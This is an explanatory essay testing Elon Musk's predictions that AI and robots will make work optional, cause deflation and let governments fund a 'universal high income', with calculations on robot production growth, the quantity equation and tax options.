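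Small error rates also add up. If a job takes ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. An employer who can't tell which results are wrong must pay somebody to check them all. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest. Change could also come suddenly, because AI that is nearly good enough saves an employer little, but once errors become rare enough, the employer can do without the checker too.

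An AI that is good enough to do a task may still cost too much to use. Kan and colleagues say Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. It costs $40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cheaper models will probably take over many of those tasks as they improve, so this obstacle looks temporary.

The law may delay automation for longer. Somebody has to be responsible for a wrong diagnosis or a collapsed bridge, and many countries require a licensed person to sign off on medical and engineering work. Musk told Diamandis in January that Tesla's robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade. Even if the robots could perform surgery well, regulators would have to approve them, hospitals buy them, insurers cover them and patients accept them. Voters could also object. Beddoes suggested that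 people might become scared enough to try to stop AI, and Musk offered no plan for preventing that. A delay of five or ten years in medicine, law and transport would make Musk wrong about 2036.

Some customers will want a person however capable machines become. A phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet people still pay to watch him play, which weakens Musk's comparison. The home-grown vegetables at Musk's imaginary dinner are worth something to the guests because a friend grew them. If enough people feel that way about teachers, waiters or therapists, human work will survive as a paid service and not just as a hobby, though nobody knows how much extra customers would pay.

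There is also an old economic argument, known as comparative advantage, that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or look after two patients, while a person can write one report or look after one patient. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write the reports and for people to look after the patients, because the machines' advantage is smaller there.

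The argument is a better reason to expect jobs to survive than to expect wages to hold up. If anyone can rent another machine for a dollar an hour, and it does an hour of a nurse's work in half an hour, employers have no reason to pay a nurse more than 50 cents an hour. There would still be jobs, but nobody could live on the pay. Musk's view that work will be optional therefore depends on machines being cheap and plentiful as well as clever, and physical work would require a great many robots.

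### Are humanoid robots ready?

Musk told Beddoes that a robot would be "more or less an end effector", with some intelligence of its own but managed by a large AI model. If he is right, each improvement in AI models also makes robots more useful, and makers needn't program a machine separately for every job.

There is some evidence that this works. Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not build for robots. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, according to Hinchcliffe. But Hinchcliffe points out that skill in a simulation is not the same as having a fleet of humanoid robots. Unlike simulated arms, real robots wear out and can hurt people if they drop something.

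Musk praised China's robot makers and described a video of a boxing match in which a robot kept fighting after its head came off. Boxing requires balance and sturdy joints, but it doesn't require a robot to complete a useful task. To replace a cleaner or an electrician, a robot would have to work unsupervised for hours in unfamiliar buildings. Tesla has repeatedly delayed production of its Optimus robot.

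Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who has written with Konrad Kording about AI and work, agrees with Musk that work is heading toward full automation. But she told Rogelberg that she doubted Musk's timetable, even when it was still 10 to 20 years. AI software is quickly getting cheaper, with companies paying $2.50 per million tokens in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. Robots remain expensive, and most are built for one narrow purpose. She argued that people have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, and that progress on a technology tends to get harder the longer people work on it. She also thought that firms were adopting AI more slowly than many had expected.

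Her point about old technology is persuasive for motors, gears and batteries. It is weaker if control software has been the main limit on robots, because that software is now improving as fast as the rest of AI. A robot that could learn any job would also sell in much larger numbers than a specialised one, which should lower its price. But factories would have to build the robots, and software can't do much to speed up the construction of a factory.

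### How fast would the number of robots have to grow?

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If half of them do mainly physical work, and a robot working 120 hours a week can replace three people working 40, replacing all the physical workers would take nearly 600 million robots. Driverless lorries, harvesters and other specialised machines could do some of the work, so the table also shows a much lower target.

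If the world has N humanoid robots at the end of 2026 and the number grows by a rate g each year, then reaching 500 million by the end of 2036 requires

N × (1 + g)^10 = 500 million.

If there are 100,000 robots at the start, their number would have to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, or about 134% a year ((1 + g)^10 = 5,000, so g ≈ 1.34). The starting numbers in the table are assumptions, and the last is deliberately generous.

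| Robots in use at the end of 2026 | Yearly growth to reach 100 million by 2036 | Yearly growth to reach 500 million by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 151% | 195% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 134% |
| 1 million | 58% | 86% |

Few manufactured products have grown this fast. Apple's iPhone sales grew about 53% a year for seven years, from about 12 million in the 2008 financial year to 231 million in 2015. An iPhone is far simpler to build than a robot, and Apple could use suppliers that already made parts for other phones.

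In the middle row of the table, reaching 500 million robots would mean building almost 290 million in 2036 alone, about three times the number of cars, lorries and buses the world now makes in a year. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $8.6 trillion, but buyers might well find the money. A $30,000 robot that works 120 hours a week for three years costs about $1.60 an hour, before electricity and repairs. That would be less than almost any wage in a rich country, though not less than many farm workers earn in poor ones.

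So if the robots worked, the problem would probably be timing rather than demand. Manufacturers have little reason to build millions of robots before they can do the job. If capable robots arrive only at the end of 2030, and 100,000 of them exist by then, their number would have to more than quadruple every year to reach 500 million by the end of 2036. Robots could help build more robots, as Musk's "quasi-infinite economy" requires, but people would still have to plan, equip and staff the factories that made the first few million.

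### What forecasters expect

Experts who study AI generally expect automating even office work to take longer than Musk does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys about the future of AI, asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI on sale to the public that outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues. It must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panel members estimated the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

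The median expert put the chance of this happening this century at 80% and the year at 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave the same chance but put the year at 2047. Assuming it happens this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying 25% by 80% gives roughly a one in five chance by 2039, and a lower chance by 2036.

This milestone is easier to reach than Musk's in two ways. It leaves out physical work, and it could be met by AI that costs five times as much as a worker, which would not replace many people. It is harder in another way, because it requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals, and employers don't need that. AI that matched an average employee at half the price could eliminate a great many jobs long before the panel's milestone.

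The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and might well give earlier dates today. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index was then about 4%, a tenth of what it is now. The same survey asked for the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, but Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

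Leaders of AI companies expect faster change. Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs is the best known, though it covers far fewer jobs than Musk's prediction. Some independent forecasters have also come to expect faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company will be able to do without its human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows the work down. That would automate one occupation, in the industry that knows most about AI, but such systems could then speed up progress on automating others.

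Recent experience favours the company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

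If Musk's ten-year timeline lengthened by the same proportion, machines would become able to do nearly every job between 2036 and 2056. That range includes the panel's dates for office work. But Todd's comparison covers short-term forecasts about AI models, and robot factories are likely to fall further behind schedule than software.

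## Deflation: would prices fall even if governments created money?

Musk is right that prices can fall while a government creates money, as long as output grows faster than the money supply. Whether they would fall depends almost entirely on his forecast for output. If output rose elevenfold in ten years, a government could multiply the money supply by five and prices would still fall by more than half. If output kept growing by about 3% a year, the same increase in the money supply would nearly quadruple prices.

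Even in a boom, a government could create more money to stop prices falling, so lasting deflation would be partly a policy choice. So far AI has pushed some American prices up, because companies are spending heavily on data centres before the promised goods exist.

### Musk's formula

In The Economist's interview, Beddoes made the textbook objection to the cheques. If people have more money but shops have no more goods, buyers compete for what there is and sellers raise prices. Musk replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services", so prices would fall if goods multiplied faster than money. Beddoes said she was willing to believe that and returned to the politics.

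Strictly speaking, that ratio helps to determine the level of prices, and inflation is the rate at which the level rises. But Musk's reasoning is a simplified version of a standard piece of economics called the quantity equation:

money × velocity = prices × output, or M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply. V is velocity, or how many times a year people spend the average dollar on goods and services. P is the general level of prices, and Y is output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. Both sides equal a year's total spending, so the equation is true by definition. If a village has $100 and people spend each dollar four times a year, they spend $400. If the village produces only bread, 200 loaves a year, a loaf costs $2.

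Rearranging the equation gives P = M × V / Y. Musk's version leaves out velocity (V), which is valid only if velocity stays constant. He told Kamath on People by WTF (2025) that people try to make inflation more complicated than money and output, but "it's that simple".

On the usual broad measure of money, American velocity fell from about 2.2 in 1997 to about 1.4 in 2019, then dropped by about a fifth in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept people from spending. Money grew much faster than output over those years without a matching rise in prices.

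### Two examples

Suppose the money supply grows fivefold by 2036, or 17.5% a year, and velocity doesn't change. The fivefold increase is an assumption, because Musk gave no figure for how much money the government would create.

If output grows elevenfold, as in Musk's "thousand percent" example, then

P in 2036 / P in 2026 = 5 / 11 ≈ 0.45.

Prices fall by about 55%, or 7.6% a year. A $100 basket of shopping costs $45 in 2036.

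If output grows by 3% a year instead, it is only 1.34 times as large after ten years, and

P in 2036 / P in 2026 = 5 / 1.34 ≈ 3.7.

The $100 basket costs about $370, and inflation averages 14% a year. The table adds some cases in between.

| Growth in output per year | Output after ten years | Prices after ten years | Average change in prices per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times | 3.7 times | +14% |
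| 7% | 2 times | 2.5 times | +10% |
| 10% (China's long boom) | 2.6 times | 1.9 times | +7% |
| 17.5% | 5 times | unchanged | 0% |
| 27% (Musk's example) | 11 times | 0.45 times | −7.6% |

Even growth as fast as China's would leave substantial inflation. With smaller cheques, deflation would take less growth. If the money supply grew by only 5% a year, prices would fall once output grew faster than that. But Musk promises everyone a high income, which makes it harder to assume that the government would create little money.

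A change in velocity could alter any of these results. In the elevenfold case, prices would not fall if velocity rose to 2.2 times its present level. Musk's predictions could push velocity in either direction. People who expect lower prices next year may put off buying things, which lowers velocity and makes prices fall further. But anyone who believes that money won't matter in 2036 should want to spend theirs before then, which raises velocity and prices.

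### Sanyal's objection

Musk made the same argument on X in April 2026, writing that AI and robotics would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase ...". Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reprinted the post. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist on the Indian prime minister's advisory council, disagreed. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, he said that AI would not raise output far enough beyond money or demand to eliminate inflation. He also expected new technology to create new jobs, as it has before, and said that universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it.

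In these remarks Sanyal offered a rival forecast of output but no calculation to support it. He was right to bring in demand, though, because prices depend on how much people spend as well as on how much money exists. The United States seems less likely to go bankrupt than to suffer inflation, because its government borrows in dollars and the country can create more of them. A government that borrows in a foreign currency could run out of money, as could a euro-zone country, which cannot create euros by itself.

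Other critics gave Musk partial credit. Reason called him "almost certainly right" that AI would put downward pressure on prices, as any technology that raises productivity should. That pressure may not cause deflation, because other things can push prices up at the same time. Karl Widerquist, a scholar of basic income, described the claim of no inflation as possible but naïve in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

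### Money arrives before the goods

A government can create money much faster than anyone can build a robot factory. In 2020 the first American pandemic payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after Congress approved them. If people lose their jobs before robots are producing much, the government will have to send cheques while goods are still scarce.

Suppose the money supply grows fivefold at a steady pace by 2036, while output grows by 3% a year until 2030 and then fast enough to reach eleven times its starting level by 2036. Prices would rise by 69% in the first four years, then fall by about 20% a year for the next six. In that case, Musk would be right about 2036 even though Beddoes was right about the years before it.

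Cheques that only replace lost wages would add less to demand than this example suggests. If a firm stops paying a clerk $50,000 a year and the government pays the clerk the same amount instead, the clerk spends no more than before. But the firm now has an extra $50,000. If it leaves the money in the bank, total spending hardly changes. If it buys more computing power, total spending rises, and the firm competes with everyone else for chips and electricity.

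AI companies are already doing this on a large scale. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the American central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), pointed to signs that AI investment was raising the prices of chips, high-tech equipment and software. She also mentioned construction workers, electricity and water. A data centre needs all of these before it can produce anything.

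The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), from the September meeting of the officials who set interest rates, list the AI boom among the causes of higher inflation because it had raised the prices of technology-related consumer goods. The other main causes were tariffs and conflict abroad, which had made energy and other inputs more expensive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* that by late October several officials thought the pressure on prices had spread beyond the industries that build data centres.

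### What central bankers expect

Some Fed officials think AI will eventually lower inflation, but they have become less optimistic about the near term over 2026. The minutes of their January meeting included hopes that a productivity boom would lower inflation, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. At the June meeting, many officials expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology and electricity. Some also said that AI would in time cut production costs and put downward pressure on inflation, according to TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026). These officials were predicting disinflation, or slower price rises, whereas Musk expects prices to fall. By October officials were increasingly treating the AI boom as a lasting source of inflation, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October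 vote* (Almazora, 2026).

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in 2026, is closer to Musk's view than many of his colleagues are. He has argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow without worsening inflation, which might allow lower interest rates. In October he warned that AI would be a "shock" with a possibly "very bumpy" path to greater wealth, and he promised to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). A month later he gave a speech about AI that did not mention inflation, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called Warsh's view a long-run bet, made while AI is clearly adding to inflation.

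The two views are compatible if data centres raise prices for a few years and AI then lowers costs for much longer. The dispute is over how long data centres will keep raising prices. Musk's forecast requires companies to keep building ever larger data centres, and demand for power and equipment could keep growing as long as they do.

### Could a government stop prices from falling?

The Fed aims for 2% inflation a year, so it would try to prevent the deflation that Musk predicts. It can lower interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow, and banks create new deposits when they lend. It can also create money to buy bonds. If output grew elevenfold by 2036 and the Fed wanted prices to rise by 2% a year, the money supply would have to grow about 13-fold, or 30% a year, assuming that money changed hands as often as it does now.

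Japan is a reason to doubt that central banks always succeed. Its interest rates were close to zero from the late 1990s, yet consumer prices fell for much of the next 15 years, usually by less than 1% a year. People and firms did not want to borrow much even at very low rates. Musk's cheques would avoid this problem because they would put new money directly into the accounts of people likely to spend it.

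Musk has argued both sides of this question. On the podcast with Kamath, he said deflation was likely because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. But he told Beddoes that the government could create money by changing a database, and there is no physical limit on the size of the numbers in a database. *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026) reproduces an April 2026 headline that has him saying governments must issue dollars to people or there will be "massive disinflation". He presumably meant deflation. If so, he was proposing the payments to keep prices from falling, and large enough payments would make his prediction of deflation false.

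A government might choose to let prices fall. The economist George Selgin has long argued that central banks should allow this when productivity rises, because prices are then falling due to lower production costs, and people with steady incomes automatically share the gains. The Fed would have to abandon its 2% inflation target to follow his advice.

The Fed may find it harder to stop AI from raising prices than from lowering them. In July, Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) reported that almost all officials would probably want tighter policy if AI demand, war or tariffs kept inflation high. The Fed raised its main interest rate to between 3.75% and 4% in September, and traders expect another increase at its meeting on 8 and 9 December. But Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that the Fed could do little about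 AI-related demand, Lichtenberg reported. To offset that demand, the Fed would have to push the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates close to recession, which would hurt people with mortgages and car loans.

### Some prices would rise anyway

Deflation can occur even if some prices rise, and prices already move in different directions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), American consumer prices rose by 3.4% in the year to August. Energy prices rose by 16.3% and prices for food away from home, such as restaurant meals, rose by 3.4%, while dairy prices fell by 0.3%.

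AI and robots would probably widen these differences. Anything that machines can make from plentiful materials should become cheaper. People would then have more money to spend on things that machines can't make more of, such as land in the middle of a popular city, and would bid up their prices.

Suppose a household spends $60 of every $100 on things that robots can make and $40 on land and other things in short supply. If the robot-made things become 80% cheaper and the scarce things double in price, the same basket costs $12 plus $80, or $92, so prices have fallen by 8% overall. If the scarce things instead rise to two and a half times their old price, the basket costs $112. That is 12% inflation, even though most of what the household buys has become far cheaper.

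The averages can also hide large differences between households. A family that owns its home would gain from cheap goods, and the land under the home might also rise in value. A family that rents in the same city could lose everything it saves on food and transport to higher rent.

### When falling prices do harm

Economists usually fear deflation because of debt. In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher described how falling prices could turn a slump into a depression. Borrowers in trouble sell whatever they can to repay their loans. These sales push prices down, and repaying bank loans also shrinks the money supply, because the deposits used to repay them disappear. Each remaining dollar of debt is then harder to earn. More borrowers go bankrupt, firms cut production and jobs, and prices fall again. Fisher estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% in dollars between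 1929 and early 1933, but that a dollar bought 75% more by the end of that period. Their debts had therefore grown by about 40% in real terms (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4).

Prices can also fall because production has become cheaper, which is the cause Musk has in mind. American prices fell by between 1 and 2% a year for much of the period from the mid-1870s to the mid-1890s, as railways and new machinery spread and output grew by around 4% a year. Even that deflation hurt farmers, who had borrowed in dollars and had to repay with crops that sold for less each year. Their anger helped turn money into the main issue of the 1896 presidential election.

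In *The costs of deflations* (2015), Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, examined up to 38 economies over 140 years. They found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and most of it came from the Great Depression. After the Second World War, economies grew slightly faster in years of deflation (3.2%) than in years of inflation (2.7%). They found no sign that high debt had made falling consumer prices more damaging, which counts against Fisher's argument. Falling property prices did much more harm, especially when households and firms were deep in debt.

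The study only partly supports Musk's calm about falling prices. Most of the post-war deflations it covers were brief, while the elevenfold example implies a fall of 7.6% a year for a decade. American consumer prices fell at about that pace from 1929 to 1933. Musk also says everyone could have a penthouse. If robots made homes that cheap, the value of existing houses might collapse while their owners still owed the mortgages, the combination that Borio and colleagues found most damaging. Rising land values could protect some owners.

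Whether borrowers could cope would depend on their incomes in dollars. In the elevenfold example, total income in dollars rises fivefold even though prices fall, because people are spending five times as much money. Somebody whose income kept up with the average could easily repay an old mortgage. But a worker who earns $60,000 and pays $20,000 a year on a mortgage might lose the job to a machine. By 2036 a cheque of about $27,000 would buy as much as the old salary did, but the mortgage payment, still $20,000, would take nearly three-quarters of the cheque instead of a third of the salary.

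The same arithmetic applies to the American national debt, which was more than $38 trillion when Musk told Kamath that AI and robotics were about the only things that could solve it. Deflation by itself doesn't make a debt easier to repay. In the example, the debt shrinks relative to national income because income in dollars grows fivefold. With no new money and constant velocity, elevenfold output would cut prices by 91% but leave national income in dollars unchanged, so the existing debt would be as large relative to income as before.

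Kamath suggested that interest rates would fall to zero after deflation began, which would make the debt a smaller problem, and Musk agreed. Pringle credits the remark to Musk. Low rates would help, but an AI boom could just as well raise them, since firms that expected large profits from robots would compete to borrow. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) quotes the Fed governor Michael Barr saying that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

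### Is deflation on course for 2028?

Musk's guess on the Kamath podcast in November 2025 implied that deflation would begin around the end of 2028. He said AI had not yet made output grow faster than the money supply, and blamed American budget deficits of around $2 trillion a year for increasing that supply.

His use of the deficit was too simple, because a deficit need not change the money supply. When the government borrows from savers, it spends money that already exists. The supply grows if banks or the Fed create new money to buy the government's bonds. A $2 trillion deficit can therefore add much less than $2 trillion to the money supply.

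Inflation has risen since he made the forecast. Consumer prices were 2.7% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier (CBS News, *CPI rose at 2.7% annual rate in December as inflation remains sticky*, 2026). By October 2026, analysts put the rate at about 4% (Rainey, *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing*, 2026). There is no official annual figure for October 2026 because a government shutdown interrupted data collection in October 2025. A separate official measure shows prices up 3.8% over the year, or 3.3% without food and energy (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026*, 2026).

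Much of the increase came from tariffs and expensive oil, which have little to do with whether AI will eventually make goods cheaper. If those pressures fade, inflation could drop quickly. But a return to 2% would be disinflation, with prices still rising, only more slowly.

The quantity equation gives a rough estimate of how fast output would have to grow for prices to fall. Prices are rising by nearly 4% a year and business output by a little over 2%, so total spending is growing by about 6%. If spending kept growing at that pace, prices would fall only if output grew by more than 6% a year. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth doesn't pass that rate until about 2030. In the slower one, it always stays well below it.

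A recession could also make prices fall by 2028. American consumer prices fell slightly in 2009, when people lost their jobs and cut their spending. A year of deflation would therefore support Musk's forecast only if output were also growing rapidly.

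## Government cheques: how would people without wages be paid?

An economy eleven times as large as today's could easily give everybody a comfortable income, but the present American economy could not. Paying each resident $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, which is more than half of what the country produces and about three times what the federal government collects. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on work, the source of income that Musk expects to disappear. Governments could instead tax spending, profits or AI itself, or own part of the AI companies. Musk did not commit to any of these options or explain why the people who own the machines would agree to share.

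### What Musk offered

Musk did not specify an amount or starting date for his Treasury cheques, or propose a new tax to fund them. When Beddoes asked whether he should pay more tax to fund such payments, he told The Economist that he had already paid more tax than anyone in history and expected to pay "many trillions" eventually.

She then asked about giving people shares in SpaceX and Tesla. "Sure," Musk said, adding that he listed SpaceX partly to let the public own some of it, since a private company can have only a few thousand shareholders. Listing helps people who have money to invest, but not someone who has lost a job and has no savings. The new shareholders also have little say, because Musk holds more than 80% of the votes.

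Beddoes brought up Alaska, which invests oil revenue in a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Musk responded that he pays about 45% in tax on his stock options, counting federal tax and part of California's, and that roughly half of the rest will be taxed away when he dies, leaving about a quarter.

Those rates don't apply to most of his fortune, because the United States taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them. If Musk keeps his shares until he dies, his heirs can sell them without paying income tax on gains made during his lifetime. The 40% estate tax would still apply, except to whatever he left to charity.

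Musk's taxes would not fund the cheques for long, even by his own reckoning. If tax takes three-quarters of his wealth, he would need a fortune of $4 trillion to pay $3 trillion. That is nearly six times what he had in late July. At $50,000 a person a year, $3 trillion would last about nine weeks.

### High income and basic income

A universal basic income is usually small enough that most people would still want a job, whereas Musk's universal high income would have to replace wages completely.

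Nearly all the evidence concerns small payments. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford Basic Income Lab count of 163 trial programmes in the United States, 41 of them still running. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped finance one of the largest, which paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They spent more on basic needs and helping others. They generally kept working, but worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

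The trials are good evidence that modest payments don't make people idle. But they can't show whether a country could pay everyone when hardly anyone works, because the money came from outside and the recipients lived in an economy where most people had jobs.

Ioana Marinescu, the economist who doubts Musk's timetable for automation, still thinks a basic income could be a suitable response to the uncertainty about AI. She told Rogelberg that American unemployment benefits depend on previous work. A young person who can't get a first job because AI does it may therefore receive nothing, but an unconditional payment would cover them.

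### What $50,000 each would cost

The $50,000 is only an example. For about 340 million American residents, including children, the bill would be

$50,000 × 340 million = $17 trillion a year.

Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) gives federal revenue and spending for the year to September. *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) puts the fiscal 2026 deficit at 6.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The money supply figure comes from Trading Economics, a website that republishes Federal Reserve data.

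| | Amount | Cost of the cheques in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | about $32 trillion | 53% |
| Federal revenue, 2026 financial year | $5.4 trillion | 3.1 times |
| Federal spending, 2026 financial year | $7.4 trillion | 2.3 times |
| Money supply, December 2025 | $22.4 trillion | 76% |

Supporters of basic income object to this kind of calculation because many people would pay back in tax as much as they received. Karl Widerquist calculated in 2017 that the net cost of a basic income at about the poverty line would be a sixth of its gross cost. The objection is sound when most adults earn wages, but in the economy Musk predicts, most people would have little income to tax except the cheque itself. The net cost would therefore be much closer to $17 trillion, minus any pensions and other benefits the cheques replaced.

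Growth makes far more difference. The next table assumes a constant population and cheques that rise with prices, so they always buy what $50,000 buys now.

| Output compared with 2026 | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (3% a year for ten years) | 40% |
| 2 times | 27% |
| 5 times | 11% |
| 11 times | 5% |

If output were eleven times today's, the cheques would take about the same share of GDP as Social Security, the public pension system, takes now. So if Musk is right about abundance, the objection that the government couldn't afford the cheques is weak.

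But "high" may not mean the same thing in a much richer country. GDP is now about $94,000 per person, and elevenfold growth would raise it to more than $1 million. Somebody living on $50,000 would then be comfortable by 2026 standards but have a twentieth of the average. If the cheques rose in line with average incomes, they would cost 53% of GDP however much the economy grew. Musk promised that anyone could have anything they could think of, which sounds closer to cheques that keep up with average incomes.

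### Creating the money

Musk's remark about creating money in a database leaves out a legal step. The Treasury pays its bills from an account at the Federal Reserve, and has to fill that account by taxing or borrowing. The Fed can create money to buy government bonds, but it decides for itself whether to do so. Congress would have to authorise the cheques, and Musk's plan would also need either the Fed's cooperation or a new law.

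Paying for the whole $17 trillion this way would increase the money supply by three-quarters in the first year. A fivefold increase over ten years, the example used earlier for prices, would fund about $26,000 a person each year. Whether that caused inflation would depend on how fast output grew. If there was inflation, people with cash, bank deposits and bonds would bear much of the cost, while the owners of land and robots would largely escape it.

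Borrowing from investors would avoid creating money, but the government's debt has already passed $40 trillion, according to Reuters. Interest cost $1.36 trillion in the last financial year, equal to a quarter of government revenue.

### Taxing wages and spending

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in around 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%, with only about a fifth of the income tax coming from business and investment income. The two taxes made up 85% of federal receipts between October 2025 and April 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*, 2026). If wages halved and nothing else changed, the government would lose about $2 trillion a year.

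Profits would presumably rise as wages fell, but governments usually tax profits at a lower rate. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on European budgets. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Output across the European Union grows by 12%, but budget deficits rise by nearly 1% of output because tax revenue grows by less than the economy and people want more public services as they get richer. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits fall by 1.5% of output.

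The scenario is much milder than Musk's. Everyone who wants a job still has one, wages rise, and nobody receives a new government cheque. So growth helps pay for public spending, but a government can't count on existing taxes to raise enough from it.

As wages lose importance, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would shift taxation towards spending. They show that a constant tax on consumption at rate t works like a tax of

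t / (1 + t)

on both wages and the wealth people already have. With a sales tax of 25%, somebody who earns $100 can buy goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax, just as with a 20% income tax. But the sales tax also reaches a shareholder who has never earned a wage, as soon as that shareholder buys something. Firms' purchases of machines are exempt, so it doesn't discourage them from building more.

The problem with a consumption tax is that rich people can delay paying it by not spending their wealth. Someone who owns $100 billion in shares and spends $50 million a year pays tax only on the $50 million, and the rest is untaxed until they or their heirs spend it. Musk's robots would also have to build many more robots before they could produce abundance, so for several years much of the economy's output might go into machines that a consumption tax doesn't cover.

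Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme version of this, in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything. People would then need a tax on the AI systems' capital. Taxing too much now would leave less capital to tax later, just as cutting too many trees in a forest leaves fewer to cut later. In a simple model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

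They don't propose such a tax for today's economy, but if American capital is worth two and a half years of output, a 4% tax on all of it would raise about $3.2 trillion now, less than a fifth of the cost of the cheques. If capital grew elevenfold along with output, the same tax would raise twice what the cheques cost. All this assumes that humans would still be in charge, which Musk doubts.

### Taxing profits, robots and computing power

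Taxing some profits is less likely to discourage investment than taxing others. Suppose investors will build a robot factory if they expect to earn at least 8% a year, and it earns 20%. A tax on the first 8% might stop them from building it, but they would still build it if the government taxed only the other 12%, which economists call rent. Rents can come from monopolies, scarce land or data that nobody else can copy. Tax officials struggle to identify them, since a 20% profit may be a reward for risking heavy losses.

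The existing American tax on company profits is not raising more money as AI spreads. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the financial year. Profits rose for at least part of that time. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in the third.

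Much of the fall is probably due to a 2025 law that lets firms immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment. Many economists like such deductions because they leave ordinary returns on investment untaxed. But with them, the Treasury collects least from AI companies while the companies are building fastest, which may be when people who have lost their jobs first need the money.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots or computing power for now, although such taxes are easier to explain to voters. They compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They prefer to tax what AI produces for consumers, for instance with a small charge on the text a chatbot writes or on a visit from a cleaning robot. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit if governments left computing power untaxed. The company had no input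 into the work.

Other economists see more reason to tax AI directly. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon. Marinescu told Rogelberg that taxing companies that benefit from AI would slow its adoption, which she counts as an advantage because workers would have more time to find other jobs. Slower adoption would also delay the abundance that should eventually pay for Musk's cheques.

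### Owning a share of the machines

A government that owned part of the AI industry would not have to work out how to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood compare public shareholdings to insurance because the shares should become very valuable if AI replaces most workers, which is when people would need another income. If AI disappoints, the shares would earn little, but people would still have their wages.

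The government has to acquire the shares before they rise in value, but it is borrowing $2 trillion a year and has no spare cash to buy them. It could instead impose an equity tax, which companies pay in newly issued shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes a version of this tax, aimed at makers of generative AI, to Bearer-Friend and Polcz.

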